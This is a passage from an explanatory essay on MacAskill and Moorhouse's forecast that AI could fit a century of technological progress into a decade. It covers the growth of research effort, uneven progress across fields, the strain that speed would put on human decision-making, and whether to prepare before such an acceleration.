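All of these institutions are slow. Thirty years passed between the signing of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the destruction of the last declared stocks. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably speed up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, starting soon after AI matches human researchers. At that pace, thirty years would bring three centuries of progress.

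They base their forecast on the growth of research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI systems' total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's. In their simple model, making a century of progress in ten years requires about a 1,000-fold increase in AI research effort. They raise this requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and expect AI research effort to grow at least ten billion-fold.

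The margin looks enormous, but it depends on how far extra thinking can replace laboratory work. In the 2025 virus trial, AI gave novices little measurable help with laboratory tasks, and clinical trials take months no matter how capable their designers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving faster than drug development. Dangerous software might then arrive long before dangerous biotechnology, and defences that need factories or human trials might arrive last.

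If events sped up, human decision-making would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

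MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree with the objection that people should concentrate on making AI safe and leave everything else to a superintelligence, which could solve other problems far better. A long manual search for new drugs, for example, has little point if AI will soon do it much faster. But a new weapon might arrive before an AI that can defend against it. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and company heads who take office before an acceleration may still hold power during it. Some opportunities also close early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many drones they build later.

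How much to do in advance depends partly on how useful the precautions would be if the forecast is wrong. Cleaner air would prevent colds and influenza in any case, and a stockpile of respirators would be useful in an ordinary pandemic. A strict limit on AI development would be expensive if the danger turned out to be small, so the case for it depends more on the forecast being right.

One advantage of waiting is that agreements may become easier to verify. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could eventually check compliance while protecting private information, which might make a biological weapons treaty enforceable. But states would still have to agree to the checks, and that may be easier while none of them knows who will be ahead.
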